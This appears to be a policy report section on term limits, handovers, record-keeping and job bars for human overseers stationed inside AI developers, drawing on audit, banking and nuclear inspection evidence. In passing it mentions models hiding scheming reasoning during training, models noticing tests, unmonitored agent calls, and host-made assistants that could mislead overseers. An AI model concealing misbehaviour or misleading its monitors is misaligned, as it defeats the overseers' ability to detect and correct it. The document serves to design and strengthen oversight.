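In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz linked early changes of partner to restatements and to faults found by PCAOB inspectors. They found no such link when a retirement, promotion or similar event explained the change. Firms were apparently removing some partners whose work was poor. But a firm may also remove a partner because the client objects to a strict audit. The paper's 2017 version gives Arthur Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from the Enron audit as an example. An AI developer could press for an overseer's removal in the same way, so a rule on tenure should require a written reason whenever an overseer leaves early.

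### How the successor gets to know the client

New partners may change little because the client often knows them already. For *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations*, Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 American audit partners about how their firms handle rotation. The partners described a long process in which the firm usually chooses the successor deliberately and works to maintain its relationship with the client. An earlier version, *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Audit Partner Transitions*, adds that the partners came from five of the largest firms, and that firms planning a change consider pressure from clients as well as regulators.

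The client may also help choose the new audit partner. Accountancy Age's *Partner rotation* describes firms that plan years ahead so that companies can interview possible successors and get to know them. At one company, the finance chief and the head of the board's audit committee interviewed two candidates and chose one six months before the financial year ended. Leading firms want the incoming partner to have as good a relationship with key people at the client as the outgoing partner has.

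The PCAOB data show signs of this preparation at larger clients. Total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's fifth year, and the new lead partner's hours did not rise significantly in the following year. Gipper and colleagues infer that the successor had already been "shadowing" the outgoing partner. At smaller clients they found no sign of shadowing, and the new partner spent extra hours learning the job in the first year.

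Shadowing saves time and preserves site knowledge, but the successor may also pick up the outgoing partner's view of what is safe to ignore. Nobody has shown that this explains the missing fresh look at large clients, which differ from small ones in many other ways. A sending organisation can keep the handover and still reduce the risk by choosing the successor itself and letting the host object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest. The newcomer can also examine one system and write down any concerns before reading the departing overseer's conclusions about it.

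### What happens when the firm changes

Opponents of firm rotation argue that a new auditor is the easiest to deceive. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had not been cited. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and they found no evidence that it became more likely after many years.

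Gipper and colleagues also studied 431 changes of audit firm. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the new firm's first audit than in other audits. The new firms were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results mainly to unfamiliarity with the client, though the increased reporting of weaknesses could equally be a benefit of having new people look at the controls.

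Most of these companies changed auditor by choice. Since 1975, Italy has required companies to change audit firm after at most nine years. *Costs and benefits of mandatory audit firm rotation* (Harber, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun, 2024) summarises research on the Italian rule by Mara Cameran and co-authors, who found that the quality of reported earnings fell in the first three years after a compulsory change and was highest in the last three years of a firm's term. This is stronger evidence of a cost than the American fraud figures, because the law set the dates of the changes. It is also evidence against the idea that auditors steadily become captured, at least over nine years. After South Korea introduced firm rotation in 2006, auditors worked longer and charged more, but a common measure of quality did not change.

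Singer and Zhang reached a different conclusion by measuring how long accounting errors lasted. For American companies that had corrected their accounts, they counted the annual reports that contained each error. They measured the auditor's tenure only up to the year the error began, so that a longer-lasting error would not add to the measured tenure.

During an auditor's first ten years, each additional year of tenure made an error last about 2% longer. If that effect compounds, an error that began in the tenth year would last roughly a fifth longer than one that began in the first. After ten years, further tenure had no measurable effect. Singer and Zhang conclude that any American limit on audit firms' tenure should be shorter than ten years.

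They also used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors regardless of the state of their accounts. Errors that had begun in 2000 or 2001 ended sooner at these companies than at similar companies that kept their auditor. But the scandal gave the new auditors an unusually strong reason to scrutinise Andersen's old work. According to Harber and colleagues, other research found that audit quality did not improve at most of Andersen's former clients, though it did at smaller ones.

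Singer and Zhang could study only errors that somebody eventually found, and could not tell whether the auditor, the company or the SEC had found them. Their result still matters for the choice between rotating people and rotating organisations. Large American audit firms have rotated their lead partners since the 1970s, so one person's growing familiarity with a client probably can't explain the whole effect. The firm's own habits and past opinions may explain some of it, and limiting how long individuals serve would leave those in place.

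In 2017, South Africa's audit regulator introduced a ten-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company. Harber and colleagues interviewed the heads of audit committees and the new lead partners at companies that had just changed firms. Most of the committee heads said that the new auditors challenged managers more than they had expected, and that losing the old firm's knowledge did less harm than they had expected. Six of the nine committee heads still opposed the rule.

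The new firms had limited the harm by spending heavily on learning about their clients. Their partners supported rotation but worried about recovering these costs. Harber and colleagues see a danger that firms will try to please a new client to keep it long enough to earn the money back. Interviewees also gave no definitive example of an auditor who had become more independent in fact rather than just in appearance. The remedies they suggested included letting the new firm shadow the outgoing firm during its final audit.

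### The American proposal and the European rule

The PCAOB considered compulsory firm rotation in 2011. Opponents said that it would throw away the old firm's knowledge and raise costs, concerns the GAO had also expressed in 2003. Investors seem to have agreed, as Singer and Zhang cite research showing that share prices reacted badly to events that made the rule more likely. The idea failed because of political opposition and was never tried. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to stop the PCAOB from imposing it, and American law still requires only partners to rotate.

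The EU faced similar objections but adopted a weaker version of its original plan, which took effect in June 2016. It will take time to see how complete terms under the rule work out. A company that hired a new auditor that month reached the ten-year limit only in 2026, and an extension could postpone the change for another decade or more. Companies with long-serving auditors had to change sooner, but their experience shows what happens after a very long stay ends, not whether ten years is the right limit.

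### Why the studies disagree

Where companies choose when to change auditor, a short tenure may be a sign of trouble that already existed. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) points out that companies with aggressive accounting tend to move from one auditor to another, and that auditors tend to drop such clients over time.

Suppose that ten companies manipulate their profits and change auditor every two years, while 90 honest companies change every 20 years. At any time, all ten manipulators have an auditor in its first two years, and so do about nine of the honest companies. More than half of the companies with a new auditor are therefore cheating, and none of the companies with a long-standing auditor are. A researcher could easily conclude that new auditors fail to stop fraud, even though tenure has no effect in this example. This kind of sorting could partly explain Carcello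 and Nagy's result, but it is less of a concern for the Italian result.

Researchers also have to measure audit quality indirectly. Many rely on *accruals*, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and the timing of payments instead of cash. Unusually large accruals can be a sign of manipulation, but they also depend on the company's business and its managers' choices, so they are a poor guide to how careful the auditor was.

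Restatements are firmer evidence, but the same restatement can count for or against an auditor. If a new partner discovers a three-year-old error, a study that dates restatements by when the error began will count it against the old partner. A study that dates them by when they were announced will record it under the new partner, where it could look like a failure or a success. Anyone comparing AI overseers will need to record both when a fault arose and when someone found it.

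Inspection results come closer to measuring the audit itself, but inspectors examine only about 10% of the audits in the PCAOB data. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calls inspection results one of the few objective measures of audit firms' performance, but questions their remarkable recent improvement.

The findings may differ partly because rotation matters more where other checks are weak. That would explain why partner rotation helped in parts of China and made little difference in the United States. AI developers face few of the outside checks that American auditors do, such as annual inspections and a long history of lawsuits, so the American results are less reassuring than they look. But partner rotation in China did not help where a few firms dominated the market, and only a few organisations evaluate AI developers.

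### Applying the audit record to AI developers

The closest matches to a company audit are the safety auditor that each signatory of the White House Accord has promised to hire and the yearly audit that Illinois requires. Overseers who work inside a developer differ from auditors in ways that affect how far the evidence from auditing applies to them.

A lead audit partner who spends 293 hours a year on a client for the full five years accumulates about 1,465 hours, or roughly 37 working weeks. An overseer based full time at an AI developer passes that total in about nine months, so copying the five-year limit would allow far more contact than an American audit partner has. The comparison is rough because some pressures depend on more than hours of contact. A partner who has signed off five sets of accounts has five judgements to defend, while an overseer may complete only one assessment in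 nine months.

Auditors also work to settled standards, so a new firm already knows most of the tests it has to run. AI evaluators are still developing their methods, and more of what they know about a host is likely to be unwritten. Replacing the whole organisation could therefore be more disruptive than it is in auditing. It could also reveal more, because two evaluation organisations are less likely than two audit firms to look for the same things.

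The European Commission's objection to rotating only the audit partner also applies to invited evaluators, because they depend on developers for access just as audit firms depend on their clients for fees.

Limiting how long individuals stay therefore has some drawbacks but, on the American evidence, does little harm to quality. The case for limiting how long organisations stay is harder to judge. Long-serving firms may be slower to find errors, but new firms are often weaker at first, and a switch removes at once everyone who knows the site. The EU's longer limit for joint audits suggests a compromise: an organisation may stay longer if a second one with its own access already works at the same host.

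## Setting the term and the rotation schedule for an AI developer

### What AI proposals recommend

People who write about overseeing AI developers have given more thought to how long an assessment should last than to how long each assessor should stay. Charnock and colleagues compare three designs:

- **Fixed length.** Both sides can plan staff and desks, but nobody knows at the start how much time the work needs, and a deadline discourages evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI last summer, and stayed for six only because OpenAI agreed to further visits.
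- **Flexible length.** The assessment ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a list of tests. The two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.
- **Continuous.** With no end date, evaluators can build up site knowledge and check that a repair still works after the system around it has changed. This takes more staff, and the long contact may weaken evaluators' independence.

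Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because AI capabilities and developers' internal systems change quickly. Where there are too few evaluators for this, they would accept flexible reviews for now, repeated periodically and after major events.

They discuss rotation only briefly. They suggest that evaluators could rotate "between successive reviews" but give no interval, and a continuous assessment has no successive reviews to rotate between. For long stays, they propose that colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. Their final recommendations on independence cover editorial control, conflicts of interest and commercial ties, but not rotation.

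Leicht also recommends rotating evaluators but does not say how often. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues for persistent access so that evaluators can verify, for example, that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers. An organisation can keep this access while its staff change every year, so the proposal is compatible with almost any term for individual evaluators.

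Only one of these proposals sets a specific time limit. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues that officials should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks, and warns that supervisors may become too deferential when companies can pay far higher salaries. The longer paper behind that article lists several protections, including moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years. American bank agencies set the same limit for the leaders of their large bank teams. Whether five years suits an AI developer depends on how fast overseers learn the site and how fast they lose their independence there.

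### A model of the best term

A simple model can show how these two speeds determine the best term. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. An overseer's skill on site starts at zero and rises towards one:

skill after t years = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the learning time. An overseer has 63% of full site knowledge after one τ, and 95% after three. Independence starts at one and declines:

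independence after t years = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which an overseer's independence declines. If λ is 10%, an overseer loses about a tenth of their independence in the first year and about two fifths over the first five years.

The overseer's value at any moment is skill multiplied by independence. A captured expert therefore counts for little, and so does an independent newcomer who cannot yet find the logs. The best term, T, is the one with the highest average value over the whole stay:

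average value = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−t/τ)) × e^(−λt) dt

The exact answer has to come from a computer, but a good approximation takes only a few steps. In a stay several times longer than τ, inexperience costs about τ years of work in total, because the area under the curve e^(−t/τ) is τ. Spread over the term, that is a loss of τ/T. If independence declines slowly, the loss of independence grows from zero to roughly λT, so it averages λT/2. Adding the two gives

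total loss ≈ τ/T + λT/2

A longer term makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where −τ/T² + λ/2 = 0, which gives

T ≈ √(2τ/λ)

At this point the two losses are equal.

Suppose τ is half a year. An overseer is then 95% familiar with the site after 18 months, the midpoint of the one to two years that resident nuclear inspectors said they needed. The exact best term is about 6 years if λ is 3% a year, 3.5 years if it is 10%, and 2 years if it is 30%. The approximation gives slightly shorter terms of 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 years.

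The next table gives the cost of choosing a different term, as the percentage by which the average value falls short of the best.

| Term | λ = 3% a year | λ = 10% a year | λ = 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 25% | 12% |
| 2 years | 13% | 5% | Less than 1% |
| 3 years | 5% | Less than 1% | 4% |
| 5 years | Less than 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 10 years | 2% | 17% | 49% |

If independence declines at 10% a year, any term from two to five years comes within about 5% of the best result, so the choice between three years and four matters little. A three-year term comes within about 5% at all three rates, so it is a sensible choice when λ is unknown. A ten-year term works well only if independence declines very slowly.

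Very short stays do badly in the model. At 10% a year, a four-month stay reaches only 37% of the best average. That figure is too low for the four-month pilot at OpenAI, because Apollo Research had worked with the company before and is looking at four defined questions. A narrow task requires less knowledge of the site.

Nobody has measured λ. The American audit studies found little change in quality over a partner's five years, which would fit a low rate, but those partners spend only a few weeks a year on each client. The study of medical device plants found a difference as early as an investigator's second visit, which would fit a high rate or a sudden drop. Neither provides a yearly rate for someone who works at the host full time. Because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold uncertainty about λ becomes only about a threefold uncertainty about the best term.

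### How AI developers change the answer

Much of an overseer's site knowledge will not last at an AI developer, contrary to the model's assumption. Charnock and colleagues note that developers frequently deploy new models internally, give them more tools, change how they monitor them and introduce new ways of working. After METR told Anthropic about a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. An overseer who had learned how that part of the system worked would have had to update that knowledge the next day.

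Suppose each piece of site knowledge lasts a year on average before a change makes it useless. If τ is still half a year, an overseer's skill levels off at two thirds of the full amount. They also reach that level sooner, so at a λ of 10% the best term falls from 3.5 years to 2.8. The overseer's value falls further, by almost 30% even with the best term. Rotation cannot recover this loss. Requiring the host to tell its overseers about important changes, such as new permissions for its AI agents, would help more. Charnock and colleagues suggest using such notices to trigger new reviews.

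Some of what an overseer learns on site may stay useful long after the code has changed, such as which manager really decides whether to delay a release and which engineers will admit that a test was weak.

AI tools could also shorten the learning time, since an AI agent can search a large codebase or months of logs much faster than a person. If τ fell to three months, the best term at a λ of 10% would be 2.4 years. If knowledge also lasted only a year, the best term would be just over two years. But the tools cannot observe a meeting where people avoid a subject, and the agents that METR and Redwood Research used at OpenAI were often unreliable.

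An overseer's assistant could mislead the overseer if it runs on the host's own model. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar risk in training, where models used as graders may help the model they are grading to conceal misbehaviour. Overseers should therefore be able to use at least one tool that the host did not make, although security rules may make this difficult.

Independence may not decline smoothly either. If it falls in the first few months and then stops falling, the model no longer produces a maximum term, because each replacement repeats the early drop and loses site knowledge. The New York Fed employee's account of capture setting in within three weeks would fit this pattern. If independence instead holds up for a year or two and then falls quickly, a firm limit becomes more valuable, as long as it comes before the fall. An overseer who arrives sympathetic to the host has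 less value throughout, but the best term stays the same because the value of every possible term falls in the same proportion.

The model also treats a fully captured overseer as worthless, but one whose reassuring reports lead others to relax may do real harm, which is a reason to choose a shorter term. However, the model also leaves out the cost of overlapping staff. Counting a three-month handover as an extra cost of each change makes the approximate best term about a fifth longer, though the increase is smaller if the handover helps the newcomer learn faster.

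These adjustments suggest a limit of about two to three years for a full-time overseer at an AI developer. They justify the nuclear inspectors' ten years only if independence declines very slowly. The bank examiners' five years would be reasonable for someone who expects a slow decline and has trouble finding replacements.

### Whether there are enough people

Shorter terms need more people, and nobody seems to have published a count of those who could do this work. In Leicht's view, METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo Research is moving towards that, and the few other organisations have narrower remits. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, but many of them are professors, policy researchers or heads of organisations, so the total is a poor guide to how many could spend two years inside a developer.

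The demand is easier to estimate. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House Accord each host six overseers, who serve 24-month terms. That makes 36 posts, with 18 newcomers a year. With three-month handovers, about 41 people would be on site at any time. If everyone also spent a year away from developers between assignments, the schedule would need about 59 people.

With 12-month terms and the same year away, it would need 81. These figures assume that nobody resigns or falls ill, and that every host needs the same number of overseers. They also don't account for differences in expertise. Someone who can attack a monitoring system may not know how to look for signs of scheming in a half-trained model.

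Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but warn that organisations may first have to move staff from research and pre-release model testing. A strict term limit could make this worse by removing experienced people before their replacements are ready. An organisation that cannot fill its roster has to choose between longer terms, fewer posts and less experienced staff. Longer terms are probably the least harmful, at least up to about five years, because the model's average value changes slowly around its peak. The organisation can partly make up for the longer terms by having someone who does not work at the host review the findings.

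### A roster for six posts

An organisation with six overseers at one developer could replace one every four months, so that each serves for 24 months. If each successor starts three months before the predecessor leaves, the six handovers in those two years take 18 person-months. The six posts take 144 person-months over the same period, so handover adds 12.5% to the staffing. With 12-month terms, the six handovers happen within one year and add 25%. With three-year terms, they add 8.3%, and one overseer leaves every six months.

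The rules should state whether the handover counts towards the limit. In this example it does not, so a person with a 24-month term spends 27 months at the host.

Six posts can also provide two people for each of the three subjects that Charnock and colleagues consider most urgent: how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. If the two people on a subject start 12 months apart, at least one of them will always have spent a year on site.

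| Subject | Replacement months in each two-year cycle |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | 0 and 12 |
| Permissions and security controls | 4 and 16 |
| Alignment of models | 8 and 20 |

If all six people arrive on the same day and one leaves every four months, two of them will leave before they have served a year. The organisation could instead send four people at the start (two for monitoring and one for each of the other subjects) and add the last two after four and eight months. The first four would leave after 12, 16, 20 and 24 months, and everyone after them would serve a full term. However, the team would be smaller for the first eight months.

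The alternative is to replace all six overseers at once. If τ is again half a year and we ignore the handover, the staggered team's average site knowledge moves between 66% and 83% of the full amount. A team replaced all at once starts at zero and reaches 98% just before it leaves. Both teams average about 75% over two years, but the second spends its first six and a half months below the staggered team's lowest point.

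A handover would reduce this drop, but it would put twelve overseers in the host's offices for three months. The host would also know when its overseers were weakest. Charnock and colleagues warn that predictable reviews give developers time to prepare, and a developer could similarly schedule a contentious decision for the month after the whole team is replaced.

The one advantage of replacing everyone at once is that it is more likely to remove a shared blind spot. When people leave one at a time, those who remain teach each newcomer what the team considers normal, so a blind spot can outlast all the original members. An organisation could get much of this benefit by keeping the staggered team and bringing in two or three people from elsewhere for a few weeks each year to examine one subject from scratch. If they find little new, the team loses only the time spent answering their questions.

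### Handover

The NRC also stations inspectors at plants that make nuclear fuel from especially sensitive material, and has separate rules for them. Under its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a new inspector normally works alongside the departing one for about three months, and an overlap of more than six months needs a senior manager's approval. These limits are tighter than at power reactors, where a successor may arrive up to a year early.

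The NRC allows less than the three months because it recognises that people resign or transfer at too short notice for a proper handover. Managers may then send other qualified inspectors to cover the site, or decide that the newcomer has enough experience to work alone. AI evaluators are in such demand that sudden departures may be common, so a schedule should not depend on every handover taking place. If two people cover each subject, the one who stays can at least explain what their colleague was working on.

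In the model, an overseer has acquired 39% of full site knowledge after three months. A longer handover would raise this figure, but it would cost more and give the departing overseer more time to pass on their opinions. Much of the handover should cover what is hard to learn from documents. The departing overseer can take the newcomer to the meetings where people argue about releases, show them which internal dashboards are wrong, and introduce them to staff who have agreed to meet them. The two should also go through every unresolved concern together, including those the departing overseer considers unimportant.

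### Minimum stays and extensions

The NRC's four-year minimum would be longer than the whole term suggested here for an AI developer, but a one-year minimum would be reasonable. In the model, an overseer's site knowledge averages 57% of the full amount over a one-year stay and 75% over two years. If a manager repeatedly moves people after a year, the team loses much of its most productive time.

A minimum stay should bind both the organisation and the host. Charnock and colleagues mention that an agreement could include an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause would defeat a minimum stay, because the host could end everyone's assignment as soon as the findings looked bad. A security breach or serious misconduct would still justify removing one person early, if the host gives its reasons in writing and the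 organisation can send a replacement at once.

An incident is the clearest reason to extend an overseer's term. A workable rule would allow an extension of up to three months, with the successor still arriving on the original date. The departing overseer would work only on the incident and hand over everything else. Investigators could then use that person's knowledge without prolonging their influence over the rest of the work.

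Training runs are a harder case. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model can show signs of scheming partway through training and then learn to hide that reasoning, so that someone evaluating the finished model may find no trace of it. They also cite a study in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An overseer who watched a change like that would be better able to interpret the finished model than one who arrived a month later.

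But a large developer may nearly always have an important training run in progress, so "until the run ends" could extend a term permanently. A better rule would let an overseer stay only if the run began well before the end of their term and is planned to finish within three months of it. Otherwise, the host should save intermediate versions of the model and its test results, and the successor should take over at one of those points.

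An AI oversight body could also copy the NRC's distinction between routine and unusual extensions. A manager could approve an extension of a few weeks for practical reasons, and someone outside both the oversight body and the developer would decide on anything longer.

### Moving between developers

Rotation sends an experienced overseer from one developer to another, which may be a direct competitor. The overseer can leave written material, such as research plans and descriptions of how the company trains its models, in the host's offices. But the overseer also learns how engineers approach a security problem, which methods failed and where the engineers think their own systems are weak. Charnock and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, and the overseer can't leave it behind.

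A leak can be accidental. An overseer might ask engineers at the second developer why they do not filter their training data in a particular way, and the question alone would suggest that someone else does. Requiring overseers to wait before taking a job with a competitor would not prevent this, because a rotated overseer arrives at the competitor as an inspector with wide access.

Some transfer of knowledge between developers is desirable. Wills expects supervisors to spread good safety practice from one developer to another, and an overseer who has worked at three companies can judge whether an excuse is normal in the industry. But the same fact can be both a safety lesson and a trade secret. Suppose an overseer knows that a monitoring method failed at the first host and finds the second host relying on it. Warning the second host may expose the first host's weakness, and the second host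 stays unprotected if the overseer says nothing.

The sending organisation should make that decision instead of the individual. It could ask the first host to fix the fault and then send every developer a description that does not name the source. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a fix, the organisation could warn the other developers immediately and leave out the details. The rules should set out this procedure in advance, since a host is unlikely to agree to it during a dispute.

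Three other measures would reduce the risk:

- **A gap between hosts.** Six months to a year would probably let many technical secrets lose much of their value, for the same reason that site knowledge expires. During the gap, the overseer could review the findings of colleagues at other developers without meeting those developers' staff.
- **A change of subject.** Someone who studied training methods at one developer could work on monitoring at the next. They would be less likely to use or reveal what they know, though they would also have more to learn.
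- **Narrower access to secrets.** Apollo Research already aims to keep sensitive information to as few people as practical. Overseers cannot pass on what they never saw, but an organisation that applies this too strictly will leave successors without the background they need.

Charnock and colleagues argue that well-restricted evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to join a competitor directly. That is a fair point, but an overseer may have seen the work of more teams than most employees have. If developers remain worried, they may give less access to anyone who has worked at a rival. Rotation would then appear to work even though the new overseers learned very little.

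### Returning to the same developer

The NRC's policy for fuel plants is stricter than its four-year bar on returning to a reactor site. An inspector should not normally return to the same fuel plant at all, even after another assignment, but may move to a neighbouring one with a different operator.

Barring overseers from returning for a long time wastes less site knowledge at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because much of that knowledge would be out of date within a few years anyway. Friendships with the developer's staff are likely to outlast it. This is a good argument for a bar of several years, but whether an organisation can maintain one depends on how many developers it works with.

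An organisation with access to three or more developers can easily manage a four-year bar on returning to the same one. An overseer who leaves the first and spends 27 months at each of two others has been away for four and a half years. If the organisation has access to only two, the overseer has to wait another 21 months after finishing at the second, and many would take a different job instead. Such an organisation might do better with a two-year bar and a rule that returning overseers work on a different subject and do not review their own earlier conclusions.

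The NRC also requires its fuel plant inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, to help them stay objective. This takes little time and gives inspectors a comparison before they have grown used to one place. An overseer who visited another AI developer would see a competitor's secrets, so a week with colleagues at the sending organisation may be more practical.

### Records that outlast people

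A successor can use only what a predecessor was allowed to write down and keep. Developers will want evaluators to use company laptops, to take no copies off site, and in some cases to delete their notes when they leave. Charnock and colleagues accept that such restrictions can protect secrets, but warn that too much control over notes could undermine evaluators' independence. If the developer deletes an overseer's account on the overseer's last day, each rotation also destroys the site knowledge stored there.

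The agreement should therefore state that working records belong to the assignment and pass to the next overseer. They can stay in the host's building if the host cannot alter or remove them. A third party could hold an encrypted copy, which would also protect the records if the host ended the arrangement. The most useful records are probably these:

- minor faults, with dates, so that a successor can see a pattern
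- concerns that the team dropped, and why
- repairs that the host promised, and whether anyone checked them
- requests for access that the host refused
- tests that the next overseer can run again

Tests are especially valuable where systems change quickly. A written description of a monitoring system may be wrong within weeks, but a successor can rerun last year's attack on the current system and see whether the attack still works.

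Lawyers may discourage people from keeping such records. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that fears a similar order will prefer conversations to documents, and an overseer who wants to stay on good terms may go along. The agreement can set out how both sides will respond to a court's demand, but it cannot guarantee that the records will stay private.

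Staff who speak in confidence need separate protection. An overseer should not put their names in a file that the host could read, and should tell the successor who they are only with their consent.

### How the rules can fail

Each of these rules can appear to work while failing. The sending organisation can watch for most early signs of failure using information it already has, such as arrival dates, extension requests and draft reports.

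| Rule | How it can fail | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Term limit | Managers treat the limit as flexible for people the host likes | Lenient overseers get more extensions than strict ones |
| Minimum stay | People resign, or the host makes their work unpleasant | Several leave in their first year, soon after critical reports |
| Staggered changes | Unplanned departures fall close together | Both people on one subject have less than a year on site |
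| Handover | The newcomer adopts the predecessor's opinions | Newcomers' first reports raise no new concerns |
| Extension for an incident | Nobody formally closes the incident | A second request gives the same reason as the first |
| Move between developers | The new host restricts access for fear of leaks | People from competitors wait longer for permissions |
| Bar on return | Experienced people run out of places to work | They leave the field when their terms end |
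| Lasting records | Overseers write less to avoid legal trouble | Successors have to ask staff questions that predecessors had already settled |

Many of these signs can have innocent explanations. A newcomer may raise no new concerns because the predecessor was thorough, and a host may delay an overseer's permissions because its security team is busy. So a single case is a reason to ask questions. If the same sign appears with several overseers at one host but not at others, the organisation should change the rule or its agreement with that host before the next person arrives.

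## Limiting the influence of jobs, pay and renewal

A rotation schedule sets when an overseer leaves, but not who employs them next, who pays their organisation or who decides whether it may return. Frequent departures can give these questions more influence on the overseer's judgement.

### The last year of a term

If the hope of a job at the host influences overseers most in their final year, shorter terms leave more of the team under that influence at any time. When everyone serves T years and the team staggers its departures, about 1/T of the overseers are in their final year. That is a tenth of them with ten-year terms, a fifth with five-year terms, and half with two-year terms.

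This is an argument for slightly longer terms. Suppose that hopes of a job cost an overseer a fraction f of their value during the final year. Averaged over the whole term the loss is f/T, which has the same form as the loss from inexperience, so the approximate best term becomes

T ≈ √(2(τ + f)/λ)

If the learning time τ is half a year and independence declines at 10% a year, the best term rises from 3.2 years to 3.5 years when f is 10%, and to 4 years when f is 30%. Nobody has measured f either.

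The sending organisation can further limit the host's influence by settling an overseer's next job early. An overseer who knows they will spend the following year reviewing colleagues' findings and then move to another developer does not need the host's goodwill to stay employed.

Job security does not close the pay gap between overseers and developers' staff, though. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The ordinary US federal salary scale stops just below $200,000, although some agencies can pay specialists more. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Transluce can pay more than the government but have no shares to offer.

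### Bars on working for the host

The one-year bar on senior American bank examiners grew out of a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and for officials of Equatorial Guinea. The OCC's examiner-in-charge had overseen Riggs for about four years when he took a senior job there in 2002. In 2004 the staff of a Senate subcommittee reported that he had become more of an advocate for the bank than an arm's-length regulator, and that in 2001 he had advised his superiors against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. The OCC's current five-year limit would not have ended his assignment any sooner.

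Congress enacted the bar later in 2004 (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)). It covers anyone who spent at least two of their last 12 months at a banking agency as the senior examiner of a particular bank, with continuing and broad responsibility for examining it. For a year after leaving the agency, that person may not take pay from the bank or its holding company as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Violators can be banned from banking for up to five years or fined up to $250,000. The agency's head can waive the bar in writing in individual cases.

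The statute does not cover specialists who examine only one kind of risk, though in 2016 the Federal Reserve extended a similar restriction to more of its supervisors, including team leaders. A former senior examiner may also join a consultancy that serves the bank, as long as they do not work on that bank's business. Rotation creates another gap, because only the last 12 months count: an examiner who moves to a second bank and resigns a year later can join the first bank immediately. This gap is small, since they have not overseen the first bank for about a year.

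Making a former overseer wait a year before joining the host removes little of the job's value. Suppose the host would pay the overseer $600,000 a year more than anyone else for four years. A one-year bar only postpones that $2.4 million gain. The bar probably works mainly by making an informal job offer harder to rely on, because the host would have to keep the offer open for a year and the overseer would have to trust the host to do so.

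Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for that firm on the company's audit within the year before the current audit began. An auditor who takes one of these jobs within that year breaks no law, but the company loses its audit firm, so the company and the firm both have a reason to prevent the move. The rule does not cover junior jobs or jobs without responsibility for the accounts.

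AI evaluators could copy this rule by contract, but it could backfire. A developer could get rid of a strict organisation by hiring one of its overseers, which would disqualify the whole organisation. Because so few organisations can do the work, making the developer pay into a fund for evaluations would be a safer penalty than exclusion.

Neither bar covers job talks during the assignment, but other rules do. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, federal officials and Federal Reserve Bank staff may not work on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The American accountants' code requires auditors who are considering a job at a client to inform their firm and leave the audit. No equivalent statute covers private evaluators inside AI developers, so any such rule has to come from their own organisation's policy or the contract with the host.

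### Favours to a future employer, or a display of skill

Economists make two opposite predictions about overseers who hope to join the industry. One is that these overseers may go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that they may work harder and be stricter, because companies want to hire people who understand the rules and can find faults. Good evidence supports both predictions.

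Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which is hard to explain as firms hiring examiners who already admired them. Later patents cited the leniently granted patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

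Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and their analysts sometimes move to companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered.

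Elisabeth Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found signs that the prospect of a job at an investment bank can encourage analysts to rate complex securities accurately. Analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time, except on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten.

SEC lawyers also fit the second prediction. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that those who later joined law firms defending companies against the SEC had, on the whole, won tougher outcomes while at the agency.

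The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced careers through online CVs. More people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. This counts against the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. But banks also need more help with the rules at such times, so they might hire more former regulators regardless of how tough those regulators had been.

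These results are compatible if, as Kempf's exception suggests, people can become more careful when they hope to work somewhere in the industry but lenient towards a particular company they hope to join. A bar on later employment should therefore cover the host developer but allow jobs at most other employers. Barring overseers from the whole industry would remove their incentive to show skill and deter many good candidates from taking the role. Jobs at competing developers also need some attention, because an overseer who hopes to join a rival has a reason to be unfairly harsh on the host.

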